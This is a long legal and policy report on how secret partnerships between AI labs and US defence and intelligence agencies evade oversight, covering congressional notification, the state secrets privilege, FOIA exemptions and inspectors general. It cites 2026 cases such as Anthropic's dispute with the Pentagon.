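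Agencies' top lawyers must also notify the committees of significant legal interpretations that affect intelligence activities. But a lawyer who decides that a test is not an intelligence activity may conclude that she has nothing to report.

Agencies have previously used labels to avoid notifying Congress. The House committee complained in 2009 that the Pentagon described intelligence gathering as preparation for possible military operations, even when the operation was distant and theoretical. The work then often escaped the intelligence committees' oversight. If the Pentagon and an intelligence agency used the same lab's model, the committees overseeing each might see only part of the arrangement. The Senate committee said in August 2026 that barriers between military and intelligence programs still impede its oversight.

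A committee that hears about a test some other way, such as from a newspaper, can request the records and ask why nobody told it. The senators who wrote to the administration in August 2026 relied on Congress's power over exports. A pending proposal for advance reports on novel uses of AI would cover only use within the intelligence agencies.

### Judging what they are told

Most members briefed on a frontier model could say, as Rockefeller did, that they are not technicians. Each intelligence committee has a few dozen staff to oversee 18 agencies, and Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. In the late 1990s, the Senate committee recruited outside scientists and technology experts to advise it on matters such as the NSA's equipment. The committee now wants agencies to give leading AI companies and researchers quicker clearances or one-time access to classified information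 to help counter foreign threats. It could ask for similar access for independent researchers to advise its members.

Without such help, members depend heavily on the agency they are supposed to check. If the NSA reported that a model had scored below its danger threshold, a senator could ask for the test results, but she would need someone to tell her whether the test had missed an important kind of attack. The lab might know, but it may be reluctant to tell her if it wants the NSA's approval for its next model.

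Even members who understand a secret activity may be unable to get their committee to debate it. In May 2026 Senator Ron Wyden proposed two amendments to the classified annex of the intelligence bill, concerning secret activities that troubled him. The committee's chairman, Tom Cotton, ruled that Wyden had missed the deadline, and the committee upheld the ruling by nine votes to eight, along party lines. Wyden says he submitted the amendments five days before the meeting and was not allowed to discuss the activities. He says he could not recall the committee refusing to consider such an amendment in his more than 25 years as a member. The public cannot tell whether the activities had anything to do with AI.

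### Speaking on the floor

A member who thinks a secret program is unlawful has one strong protection, the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, which bars anyone outside Congress from questioning members about what they say in either chamber. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee meeting. The Supreme Court held in *Gravel v. United States* (1972) that the clause protected him and his aide for what they did at the meeting, but not for arranging private publication of the papers. A senator could therefore describe a classified AI project on the Senate floor without being prosecuted for the speech, but she could not safely give the same details to a reporter.

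Either chamber can censure a member who discloses classified information, remove her from a committee or expel her by a two-thirds vote. Both chambers also have procedures for releasing classified information after a committee vote, but neither appears to have used them to publish a secret over a president's objection.

Most members prefer to hint at classified information rather than disclose it. In 2011 Wyden warned on the Senate floor that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, a surveillance law. He did not explain the interpretation, and most people learned of it only when Edward Snowden leaked documents two years later.

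### The case for small briefings

Congress created the Gang of Eight partly so that it would be told more about covert operations. In 1980 President Carter did not tell the intelligence committees in advance about covert efforts to rescue American hostages in Iran. Senator Birch Bayh was furious, but a senior Republican on his committee sympathised with Carter because each extra person told could put lives at risk. Bayh suggested that future presidents tell a handful of members, so that at least someone in Congress would know. Later that year Congress put the Gang of Eight into law.

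Quiet oversight can also work. Wyden and Senator Mark Udall spent much of 2011 pressing intelligence officials for evidence that a secret program collecting Americans' email records was useful. They said the officials could not provide any, and the program ended that year. The administration said it ended the program for operational and resource reasons, so the senators may be claiming too much credit. They also said that agencies had told Congress the program was more valuable than it was, which suggests that the committees need persistent members as well as notice. Wyden and Udall were ordinary committee members, so if only the Gang of Four had been briefed, they might never have known what to ask.

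The argument about leaks is stronger for a rescue or raid that will be over in days than for an AI partnership that lasts for years. At a hypothetical leak risk of 1 in 10,000 per person per year, briefing the roughly 38 committee members outside the Gang of Eight would raise the yearly risk of a leak by about 0.4 percentage points. If politicians were ten times as likely to leak, the increase would be just under four points. That might be too much risk for the name of a spy, but it seems tolerable for the fact that an agency is testing a company's model.

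When Congress rewrote the law in 1991, negotiators from both chambers expected a president who restricted notice to Congress to restrict knowledge within the executive branch just as tightly. AI partnerships would often not meet that expectation. If 400 engineers and officials already know about a project, a president can hardly argue that 38 more people in Congress would be too many.

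## The state secrets privilege in court

People who think a secret partnership has harmed them can sue, and a judge can normally order both sides to hand over relevant documents. The government can resist by invoking the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of a lawsuit when disclosure would harm national security. Judges developed the privilege, and Congress has never written general rules for it.

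### Ending a suit or removing evidence

Two doctrines go by the name of state secrets. One ends certain lawsuits at the outset, while the other only removes evidence from them.

Under *Totten v. United States* (1876), courts dismiss a lawsuit without weighing the evidence if the claim itself depends on a secret relationship with the government. William Lloyd had spied on the South for President Lincoln during the Civil War, and his estate sued for his unpaid wages. The Supreme Court dismissed the claim because a trial would inevitably have exposed an arrangement that both sides had meant to keep secret. In *Tenet v. Doe* (2005), the Court applied the same rule to a couple who said the CIA had promised to support them in return for spying during the Cold War.

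The state secrets privilege, which removes evidence from a case, comes from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), in which the U.S. Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold documents about a plane crash. A plaintiff who can prove her case without the secret evidence may be able to continue the suit.

If a lab secretly agreed to build a model for the CIA and the agency refused to pay, *Totten* would probably prevent the lab from suing. The rule fits the Pentagon's announced AI contracts poorly because their existence is public. In a dispute over one of those contracts, the government would more likely use *Reynolds* to withhold specific documents, such as test results or logs.

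### Claiming the privilege, step by step

Elsea and Liu (2022), in *The State Secrets Privilege*, set out how a claim under *Reynolds* proceeds:

1. **The claim.** The head of the department that controls the information considers it personally and claims the privilege in writing. Only the government can do this, so if two private parties are suing each other, it has to intervene.
2. **The test.** The government must satisfy the judge that there is a "reasonable danger" of exposing matters that should stay secret for national security.
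3. **The inspection.** The more the plaintiff needs the evidence, the more closely the judge should examine the claim. The judge may read the documents in private, but should not insist on it if the government's sworn statements are convincing enough.
4. **The separation.** Where possible, the judge separates secret material from the rest, for example by having officials black out parts of a document.
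5. **The result.** If the claim is valid, the privilege is absolute. The judge cannot order disclosure however badly the plaintiff needs the evidence.

The judge then has to decide whether the lawsuit can continue without the evidence. Courts have dismissed cases in which the plaintiff could no longer prove her claim, the defendant lost a valid defence, or any trial would have risked exposing the secret.

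In 2009 the Justice Department adopted a policy under which a committee and the attorney general also review claims of the state secrets privilege. The policy rules out using the privilege to conceal lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but plaintiffs cannot enforce the policy in court.

### What the accident report contained

The documents in *Reynolds* concerned a B-29 bomber that crashed in Georgia in 1948 while testing secret electronic equipment. Nine of the 13 people on board died, and the widows of three civilians sued. The trial judge ordered the Air Force to show him the accident report so he could decide whether it was privileged. When the Air Force refused, he ruled for the widows.

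The Supreme Court reversed that ruling without reading the report. It noted that the widows had another way to find out what happened, because the Air Force had offered to let their lawyers question the surviving crew. The widows later settled for less than the trial judge had awarded them.

The Air Force eventually declassified the report, and the daughter of one of the dead men found it online in 2000. In a petition quoted by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the families said the secret project had nothing to do with the crash and blamed errors by the base commander, the mechanics and the crew. ABA Journal's *Problems and Genesis of State Secrets Privilege Detailed in Book* describes the report as containing evidence of negligence but no secrets.

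The families accused the government of defrauding the Court, but they lost. As Elsea and Liu recount, a federal judge found in 2004 that the report might reasonably have revealed something about the Air Force's engineering, even if it did not describe the secret equipment. The finding is a fair defence of the officials' honesty, since a detail about a bomber's engines might have seemed sensitive in the early Cold War. It is a much weaker defence of the outcome, because a judge who read the report could have blacked out the engineering and given the widows the findings about negligence.

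### How the privilege protects companies

A company cannot claim the privilege itself, though Elsea and Liu note that contractors have apparently tried. It can still benefit when the government claims the privilege.

In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), five men said the CIA had abducted them and flown them to places where their captors tortured them. They sued Jeppesen, a Boeing subsidiary, for allegedly planning the flights. The government intervened and asked for dismissal before Jeppesen had answered the complaint. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, agreed by six votes to five.

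The majority was willing to assume that the men could make their initial case from public evidence. It dismissed the suit anyway, because Jeppesen could not have defended itself without risking revealing how the CIA worked with companies and foreign governments. The dissenters wanted Jeppesen to respond to the allegations first, so that a judge could consider whether each piece of evidence was secret. *Jeppesen* matters for AI because many of the leading labs are in California, where federal trial judges must follow it.

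The privilege can also hurt a company. *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011) arose from the cancellation of the A-12, the Navy's secret attack aircraft. The Navy said the contractors had defaulted and demanded the return of about $1.35 billion. The contractors replied that the government had caused the delays by withholding what it knew about stealth technology. No court could test this defence without exposing secrets about stealth, so the Supreme Court unanimously refused to grant either side relief. The contractors kept the $1.35 billion but could not recover the further $1.2 billion they claimed. In 2014 they settled by giving the Navy goods and credits worth $400 million.

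The Court reasoned that both sides had accepted this risk when they signed a secret contract. A lab could face the same problem if its model failed on a classified network and the lab blamed flawed data from the agency. Because the Court let each side keep the money it already had, a lab that had been paid in advance would be much better off than one awaiting payment on delivery.

### The Supreme Court in 2022

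Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, asked an American court to order testimony from two psychologists who had worked as CIA contractors. He wanted the evidence for a Polish criminal investigation into his treatment at a suspected CIA prison in Poland. European judges and journalists had already described the prison in detail, but the United States had never officially confirmed that it was in Poland.

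In *United States v. Zubaydah*, the Supreme Court held that the government could keep the location of a CIA detention site secret even though it had been publicly reported. The Court treated confirmation by the CIA's former contractors as nearly the same as confirmation by the CIA, because they had worked so closely with the agency. Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, arguing that judges should not have to pretend not to know what everybody knows. Under this ruling, a newspaper report that a lab's engineers had helped the NSA attack a foreign network would not be enough to make those engineers testify about it.

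In *FBI v. Fazaga*, three Muslim men in southern California said the FBI had used an informant to spy on them because of their religion. They relied on a surveillance law that requires judges to review certain secret material in private and decide whether the surveillance was lawful. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this law does not displace the state secrets privilege. It did not decide whether the men's case should be dismissed.

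The Ninth Circuit revived their lawsuit in December 2024. According to Bloomberg Government's *US High Court Tosses Ninth Circuit Ruling in State-Secrets Case* (2026), the government said that decision would significantly undermine the privilege. It wanted the justices to settle whether a judge must use the secret evidence to decide if a defence is valid before dismissing a case on the basis of that defence. If so, a judge could not dismiss a lawsuit against a lab merely because secret evidence might give the lab a valid defence.

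The U.S. Supreme Court did not answer the question in *Federal Bureau of Investigation, et al. v. Yassir Fazaga, et al* (2026). Its brief April order set aside the Ninth Circuit's judgment and sent the case back to the trial court because of "recent factual developments". CAIR, a Muslim civil rights group that supports the plaintiffs, points out that the suit can still go forward.

### Claims since 2025, and how many there have been

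In March 2025 the government used the privilege to withhold details of flights that had taken deported Venezuelans to El Salvador. Judge James Boasberg wanted to know whether officials had deliberately defied his order to stop the deportations. Faulders and Charalambous (2025) report in *Administration invokes state secrets privilege to shield info on deportation flights* that three cabinet officials signed sworn statements supporting the claim.

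Law professor Ilya Somin told KEYT that the privilege claim was "bogus" because much of the information about the flights' timing was public and officials had boasted about it. Under *Zubaydah*, publicity alone does not defeat the privilege, but boasts by officials come much closer to official confirmation than press reports do. Boasberg found probable cause for contempt that April without the withheld details, and the government appealed.

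Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege* reports that the government also defeated claims that it had infringed a patent and copyrights covering a program for identifying objects.

The Justice Department does not regularly publish how often it claims the privilege, so scholars have made their own counts. Laura Donohue, a law professor at Georgetown, searched both court filings and judges' opinions and found more than 100 cases between 2001 and 2009 in which the government claimed it. Counts based only on published opinions are much lower, partly because some disputes end before a judge writes an opinion. Donohue's figure probably overstates the number of separate secrets, since dozens of lawsuits in those years concerned the same NSA surveillance program.

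Outcomes are harder to count because a judge may accept the privilege and let the case continue, or dismiss the case for another reason. In a 2005 review of reported cases, the political scientists William Weaver and Robert Pallitto found that judges had inspected the disputed documents in less than a third. Judges also rarely reject a government request to dismiss the whole case. When one did so in a 2014 suit over the no-fly list, the Federation of American Scientists' *Court Denies Motion to Dismiss State Secrets Case* first described the decision as apparently unprecedented, but a correction added later cited one earlier example.

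### Who might sue over an AI partnership

At least four kinds of people might want to sue the hypothetical lab that trained a model on intercepted messages for an intelligence agency. Secrecy would stop some of them well before anyone claimed the privilege.

The state secrets privilege could end a lawsuit by a cleared safety tester whose lab fired her after she warned that its model was unreliable. She could prove that she had good reviews and lost her job soon after a meeting, but her warning would be classified. If the lab said it fired her for mishandling secret data, the details of that would be classified too. A judge could dismiss her case because she could not prove what she said, or because the lab could not prove its reason. In *Sterling v. Tenet* (2005), an appeals court ended a CIA officer's race discrimination suit on similar grounds. If the lab fired her because the government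 had revoked her clearance, her case would be harder still, since courts rarely review the merits of clearance decisions. Her chances would be better if she had also complained about the lab's commercial model, because she could build a case on unclassified emails.

A shareholder might suspect that the directors hid a serious risk when they described the lab's government business. Federal securities law would require him to allege detailed facts before he could demand documents. He would have none, so the judge would probably dismiss the suit without the government having to intervene. He could request the lab's records under Delaware law, but the lab could not lawfully give him classified ones. He would have a more realistic case if the lab publicly lost a contract or its facility clearance, and he could show that executives had recently told investors all was well.

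Suppose the model wrongly links a doctor in Ohio to a terrorist group, and officers detain her at an airport. She may never learn that an AI model was involved, and that could end her case early. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that lawyers and journalists could not sue over a surveillance law because they could not show that the government was likely to intercept their communications. If a leak gave the doctor better evidence, the government could claim the privilege over the messages and the model's output. The plaintiff in the no-fly case challenged the constitutionality of the list itself, and the doctor could likewise argue that the government gives people no fair way to correct a mistake. A judge might be able to decide that without learning how the model works.

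A foreigner hurt in an airstrike would have even less chance. The main law that allows injury claims against the United States excludes claims that arise abroad or from combat. The lab would probably argue that it shares some of this protection.

A smaller competitor might claim that the lab stole its training method and used it in the secret model. It starts with an advantage, because it can prove from its own files that it invented the method. In *DTM Research v. AT&T* (2001), an appeals court let a small company continue suing AT&T for allegedly taking its data-mining secrets, even though the government had withheld evidence that AT&T wanted for its defence. But the competitor must also show what the lab did on the classified network. If the method is patented and the lab used it for the government with official consent, the competitor can sue only the United States. Elsea and Liu describe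 an earlier suit of this kind, in which the inventor of a cryptographic device could not get documents from the NSA.

The state secrets privilege can end even a suit that seems to have nothing to do with the government. In 2015 a New York judge dismissed a defamation case that the Greek shipping magnate Victor Restis had brought against an American advocacy group. The government had claimed the privilege without publicly explaining its interest in the group, and Restis's lawyers could not see the evidence that led to the dismissal.

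### Secret evidence in the Anthropic cases

The government has apparently not needed secret evidence in its main court case with an AI lab. When Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's decision to designate it a supply chain risk, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that officials had filed their entire administrative record on the public docket. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo. The statute allowed officials to limit disclosure, but they offered no evidence that sensitive information had prevented them from warning Anthropic in advance.

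The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists no classified filing in the first six weeks. In April 2026 the judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's September opinion, in which he cited the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

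Openness helped Anthropic in California because the judge could see how little evidence the government had. It made less difference in Washington, where the majority deferred to the defence secretary's prediction about what Anthropic might do. When a court defers this much, the government has little reason to claim the state secrets privilege.

A lawsuit over the NSA's review of frontier models would probably be different. If a lab argued that the government had wrongly blocked its model, the judge would need to know the threshold and the model's score, which are both apparently classified. The California court cited earlier rulings that the government must normally show an organisation the unclassified evidence before labelling it a security risk, but there might be little unclassified evidence to show a lab whose model was blocked.

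### How criminal trials handle the same problem

Criminal courts handle secret evidence under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980. Congress passed it partly to stop defendants from escaping prosecution by threatening to reveal secrets at trial.

| | Civil suit | Criminal trial |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the secret evidence | The government, and sometimes the judge | The government, the judge and often defence lawyers with clearances |
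| What can replace it | Whatever unclassified evidence the parties can find | A summary or an admission of facts, if the defence remains about as strong |
| Who usually suffers if it stays secret | The plaintiff | The prosecution |

If the attorney general refuses to disclose evidence that the judge considers necessary for a fair trial, the judge can dismiss the charges. A judge did so in 1989 in the prosecution of Joseph Fernandez, a former CIA station chief accused of lying about secret supplies to the Contras in Nicaragua. The Court had explained in *Reynolds* that criminal cases differ from civil suits because the government chooses to prosecute, so it would be unfair to let it also withhold what the accused needs. In a civil suit, the government is usually defending itself.

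This reasoning works less well when the government intervenes to protect a company, as it did in *Jeppesen*. Oddly, it also means that if the fired safety tester leaked her warning to a newspaper and prosecutors charged her, her lawyers might see evidence they could never obtain by suing to get her job back.

The Act would be hard to apply to civil cases. A prosecutor can protect a secret by dropping the charges, but the government cannot withdraw someone else's lawsuit. If the government automatically lost whenever it withheld evidence, people could sue over secret programs in the hope of a payment.

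### Why judges defer

Judges often say they cannot tell which details are dangerous. A fact that seems harmless, such as the number of a lab's engineers with access to a compartment, might help a foreign intelligence service that already knows the rest. Lawyers call this the mosaic theory, and Elsea and Liu note that it tends to make judges defer more to intelligence agencies. The theory has some truth in it, but the government can make the same argument about almost any fact. A judge who accepts the argument without asking what the larger picture might be provides little review of the claim.

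Judges also worry about wrongly allowing a secret to be disclosed, because an appeals court can reverse a wrongful dismissal but cannot undo a disclosure. The judge who first dismissed most of *Fazaga*, in 2012, said he did so "only reluctantly". The Federation of American Scientists' *Court Dismisses Case Based on State Secrets Privilege* quotes his view that protecting secrets may "unfortunately mean the sacrifice of individual liberties".

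These are good reasons to keep secret evidence from the public, and sometimes from the plaintiff, but weaker reasons to keep it from a judge. Federal judges already read classified evidence in criminal trials and in applications for secret surveillance. A judge might struggle to interpret a model's test results without technical help. An accident report is easier to follow, and the trial judge in *Reynolds* had asked only to read one in private.

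## Freedom of information requests and their exemptions

Someone who cannot sue over a secret partnership because she cannot show that it harmed her can still request the government's records of it. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency without giving a reason, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. The Act covers the Pentagon, the NSA and the CIA, but not Congress, the courts or the president's closest advisers. It does not cover AI labs either, so the public can get a lab's documents through FOIA only if an agency has them.

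Contracts are an obvious target for freedom of information requests. *The Pentagon's AI Contracts* (George Washington University, 2026), by the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman, suggests that contracts, rather than laws or regulations, increasingly set the rules for military AI. Reporters usually have to request a contract, whereas anyone can look up a law.

### From filing to court

A reporter first has to know that the contract exists and which office holds it. Public spending records help, but officials can remove them. Poulson's *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* describes a defence official citing national-security exceptions in procurement rules to justify deleting the records of roughly $200 million in AI surveillance contracts. In *OSD/JS on Scale AI HQ08452290064*, Cox had the award number he needed for a request about the company Scale AI,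 but the Navy still sent him to the defence secretary's office, where he had to file again.

An agency has 20 working days to respond, or 30 in unusual circumstances. The Pentagon often takes longer. According to the Department of War's *Chief Freedom of Information Act Officer Report to the Department of Justice* (2026), even simple requests took an average of 36 days in fiscal year 2025. The backlog grew by 42%, to 30,476 requests. Some people were using bots to file hundreds of requests at a time, while the department's FOIA offices had 37% staff loss or turnover. The office at the Defense Technical Information Center had no FOIA staff left.

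If the contract contains a lab's confidential information, the Pentagon normally has to warn the lab before releasing that information. The lab can object, and can sue to stop the release if the Pentagon overrules it. Officials then black out the exempt passages and release whatever they can reasonably separate from them. Since 2016, they have also had to foresee some harm from disclosure before withholding anything, unless another law forbids disclosure.

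A reporter unhappy with the result can appeal within the agency and then sue. If the agency misses its deadline, she can sue without appealing. In court the agency must prove that each exemption applies, usually with sworn statements and a *Vaughn* index, which lists the withheld passages and the reason for withholding each one. The judge can read the passages in private.

Requesters often sue before they receive any records. The War Horse, a nonprofit news outlet, asked on July 31, 2026, how senior Pentagon officials use generative AI, partly to learn whether they had entered classified data into commercial tools. The department had produced no records by September 15, when Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership’s Records* (2026) announced a lawsuit on the outlet's behalf.

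Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) concerns the unclassified framework for reviewing frontier models, which the White House would not publish. On August 7 the advocacy group asked four agencies for the framework's text, its participants and the criteria for choosing trusted partners, but not for the classified tests and thresholds. It also asked for faster handling, because each new model is reviewed under rules outsiders cannot see. One agency replied that it lacked the resources to answer within 20 days, two did not respond to the request for faster handling, and the fourth told the group to send its request another way.

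The group sued on September 1, having received no records. The ordinary deadline had not yet passed, so its better argument was that the agencies should have expedited its request.

### Exemption 1: classified records

Exemption 1 covers records that officials have properly classified under an executive order. A judge can therefore reject a classification that breaks the order's rules. Congress gave judges this power in 1974, overriding President Ford's veto, after the Supreme Court held that they could not question a record's classification.

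Officials can classify a record, such as an AI contract, after a reporter or anyone else has requested it. The information must still meet the usual standard for classification, and the agency's head, deputy head or senior classification official must take part in or direct the decision.

Judges rarely overturn exemption 1 claims, but precise figures are scarce. The legal scholar Paul Verkuil found in a 2002 study that district courts ruled against agencies in about 10% of FOIA cases in the 1990s. His figure covers all the exemptions. The rate for exemption 1 is probably lower, because judges give "substantial weight" to officials' sworn statements about national security. His figure also leaves out cases in which an agency released records to avoid a ruling, so it understates what people gain by suing.

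A requester who wins in court may still lose on appeal. In 2012 a judge ordered the US Trade Representative to release a classified paper about a negotiating position in trade talks that had already failed. He did not find the claimed harm plausible. An appeals court reversed him the following year, saying that he should have deferred to the officials' judgment about foreign relations.

Requesters have a better chance of obtaining secret records when officials have already discussed the contents publicly. In 2014 an appeals court ordered the release of much of a secret legal memo on killing an American citizen with a drone, largely because the government had publicly explained its reasoning. If a Pentagon official publicly describes what a lab's model can do, the government may similarly find it harder to withhold a document containing the same facts.

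### Exemption 3: secrecy under other laws

Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, even if the information is not classified. The Department of Defense's *(b)(3) Statutes* (2017), a list of the laws that commonly apply to its records, notes that such a statute must clearly state that the information will not be disclosed.

| Law | What it protects | A possible AI record |
|---|---|---|
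| National Security Agency Act of 1959 | Any information about the NSA's activities | Emails with a lab about testing its model |
| Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1949 | The CIA's organisation, functions and staff | The names of CIA employees on a joint project |
| National Security Act of 1947 | Intelligence sources and methods | An account of how analysts use a model on intercepts |
| 10 U.S.C. 130 | Technical data with military or space uses, if exporting it requires a licence | Instructions for running a model on a drone |

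The U.S. Code (2017) gives the last of these powers to the defence secretary. The NSA's statute is the broadest, because it protects information about the agency's activities even if disclosure would cause no damage. If the NSA held a copy of the unclassified review framework, it could argue that the document described its activities and withhold it without classifying it.

A private company can also count as an intelligence source. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), two people requested the names of the researchers and institutions that had worked on MKULTRA, a CIA program that gave people drugs such as LSD, sometimes without their knowledge. The Supreme Court let the CIA withhold the names, even those of sources to whom the agency had not promised confidentiality. The ruling would help the CIA conceal which AI lab it had hired, even for routine work.

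### Refusing to confirm or deny

An agency can also refuse to say whether it has any records. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The response makes sense when confirming that records exist would reveal the secret. If the CIA admitted holding a contract with a particular lab but withheld the text, it would still reveal that the two worked together.

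The Pentagon and its agencies, including the NSA, gave this response about 867 times in fiscal year 2025, roughly once for every 81 requests they processed. They cited exemption 3 in 621 cases and exemption 1 in 589, often relying on more than one exemption. They cited exemption 4, which covers business information, only six times.

A 2012 appeals court ruling on Google and the NSA is a close precedent for AI partnerships. In 2010 Google disclosed a cyberattack from China, and newspapers reported that it had turned to the NSA for help. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, requested records of their dealings. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny having any, and the court upheld its response. The court reasoned that an answer might show whether the NSA considered the attack a threat to government systems. It applied the same reasoning to any messages Google had sent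 the NSA unprompted.

A lab that warns the NSA about a dangerous capability would be in much the same position. The NSA could hardly deny that it tests frontier models, since Executive Order 14409 publicly gives it that job. But it could probably refuse to confirm that it had tested a particular model or that the lab had sent a warning.

### Exemption 4 after *Argus Leader*

Exemption 4 protects trade secrets, and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from someone else. From 1974, if a company had been required to supply the information, courts generally required proof that releasing it would cause the company substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future.

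The Supreme Court dropped the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, after the South Dakota newspaper *Argus Leader* asked the Agriculture Department how much each shop took in food-stamp payments. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private too (Department of Justice, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media*, 2019). It did not decide whether the promise is necessary.

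Suppose a lab tells the Pentagon that its model misidentified 4% of vehicles in a trial, and a reporter requests the figure. To withhold it under the old test, the Pentagon would have had to explain how rivals could use it against the lab. Now it can point out that the lab never publishes such results and that officials promised not to either. The lab and the Pentagon, the two parties the reporter is investigating, largely control both conditions.

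Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by two colleagues, agreed that the old test was too strict but wanted proof of "genuine harm" to the owner's business. He objected that FOIA should not be "unavailable whenever government and business wish it so". Justice Neil Gorsuch replied for the majority that Congress had balanced disclosure against other interests, including the need for companies to trust the government with information.

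The law has since moved somewhat back toward Breyer's view. Congress added the foreseeable-harm rule in 2016, after the newspaper had made its request. For requests covered by the rule, an appeals court in New York held in 2022 that an agency must also show likely harm to the company's commercial interests. The appeals court in Washington ruled in 2023 that information is not commercial merely because a company could lose business if it were released. These decisions may prevent a lab from hiding a bad test result just because it is embarrassing, though a lab could often argue that releasing the result would also help its competitors.

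Exemption 4 is also a poor fit for words the government wrote itself, since the government did not obtain them from the company. If the Pentagon proposed the phrase "minimal refusal rates", as OpenAI says, the exemption should not protect it.

### Prototype agreements

The Pentagon announced its 2025 deal with OpenAI as an "other transaction agreement", a legal category separate from ordinary procurement contracts, grants and cooperative agreements. Congress allows these agreements for research and prototypes so that companies can avoid most procurement rules, which tend to put off firms new to government work. FOIA still applies to the Pentagon's records.

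Section 4021 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Research projects*, gives special protection to some of what companies submit to the Pentagon. For five years after the Pentagon receives this material, nobody can use FOIA to force its disclosure. The protection covers proposals and their supporting documents, as well as business plans and technical information submitted in confidence, even if the company does not win an award. A proposal received in June 2025 would be protected until June 2030, although OpenAI's agreement was to last only two years. After the five years end, the Pentagon could still claim exemption 4.

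Section 4021 does not list the signed agreement among the documents it protects, so a reporter can request it. But if the agreement incorporates parts of the company's proposal, it is less clear what the Pentagon can withhold. A separate law for ordinary defence contracts also protects proposals, except those that a signed contract sets out or incorporates. Section 4021 has no such exception, so officials could argue that the incorporated passages stay secret even though they now describe what the government is buying.

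### What The Intercept obtained

The Intercept worked with Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology to request the Pentagon's agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. It asked only for final, signed documents. After it sued, the government released more than 400 pages. The original agreements became public about 14 months after the companies signed them. OpenAI's February 2026 agreement for classified networks became public a little more than six months after it was signed. When The Intercept published its findings, it was still waiting for the other companies' classified-network agreements.

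Many pages were heavily redacted. The later versions added items the labs had to deliver, but the government blacked out the descriptions, citing both military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. This overlap makes a redaction harder to challenge, because a reporter who disproved the lab's claim would still have to defeat the Pentagon's. For example, if a clause described how a model selects targets, the Pentagon could argue that an enemy would learn how to deceive the model, and the lab could argue that a rival would learn how it works.

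The government first confirmed that the document with the "minimal refusal rates" clause was the signed version, then denied it. FOIA also gave the outlet no simple way to tell which was true. A requester can ask the judge to order another search or a sworn explanation, but this takes more time. If the document was a draft, the public learned about the clause only because officials released it by mistake.

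The release was still useful. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, said it appeared to be the first explicit account of how closely the labs and the Pentagon collaborate. The release also led OpenAI to publicly deny accepting the clause, which people can check if the signed text ever becomes public.

Other requesters have received much less. 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages* reports that the Air Force Research Laboratory answered a request about its work with a generative AI company by sending many pages that were entirely blacked out. The laboratory had paid the company more than $100,000.

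### Why labs and agencies want the exemptions

Companies reasonably fear that disclosure will help their competitors, who can file requests too. A rival that obtained a lab's prices could undercut it on the next contract. FMI, the grocery trade group that won the 2019 case, made a similar argument in *Supreme Court Remands and Reverses Decision Against Food Marketing Institute* (2019), which welcomed protection for information whose disclosure would put businesses at a competitive disadvantage. The rule it won is broader, because the Court did not require proof of any disadvantage.

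Agencies' main difficulty is that they cannot release a record to the American public alone. Foreign citizens can use FOIA, and a foreign spy can read whatever an agency gives a newspaper. This is a strong reason to withhold the details of a cyber tool but a weak one to withhold a clause that forbids domestic surveillance, since an enemy would gain little from knowing about the clause.

A lab that wanted to reassure the public could publish such clauses itself, provided they were unclassified and its agreement allowed it. In July 2026 the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) released a letter urging seven of the eight companies with classified-network agreements, all except OpenAI, to publish their full contracts. Even if a company only told the Pentagon that it did not object to release, officials would find it very hard to claim exemption 4 on its behalf and would have to defend any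 remaining redactions mainly on security grounds.

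## Inspectors general, the privacy board and whistleblowers

A few officials outside a secret program have security clearances and a legal right to examine it, so they can read passages that the agency blacks out for everyone else. The main cleared overseers are agencies' inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a small agency that reviews counterterrorism programs.

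### What each watchdog may see

| Watchdog | What it may see | Who can block it | Who can dismiss its leaders | Whom it tells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon inspector general | The department's records, and contractors' records by subpoena | Defence secretary | President | The secretary and Congress |
| CIA inspector general | The CIA's records | CIA director | President | The director and the intelligence committees |
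| Inspector general of the intelligence community | Records of programs under the director of national intelligence | Director of national intelligence | President | The director and the intelligence committees |
| PCLOB | Records on counterterrorism, except covert action | Attorney general, if it needs a subpoena | President, unless the courts decide otherwise | The president, Congress and, where secrecy allows, the public |
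| GAO | Most agencies' records, but little about core intelligence work | President and intelligence chiefs | Only Congress | Congress and usually the public |

Suppose an AI lab's model, trained on intercepted messages, keeps linking innocent people to terrorism. The inspector general of the intelligence community could demand the test results and question the lab's engineers, because the office's right of access covers contractors' employees. An agency cannot lawfully refuse merely because it has put the work in a classified compartment.

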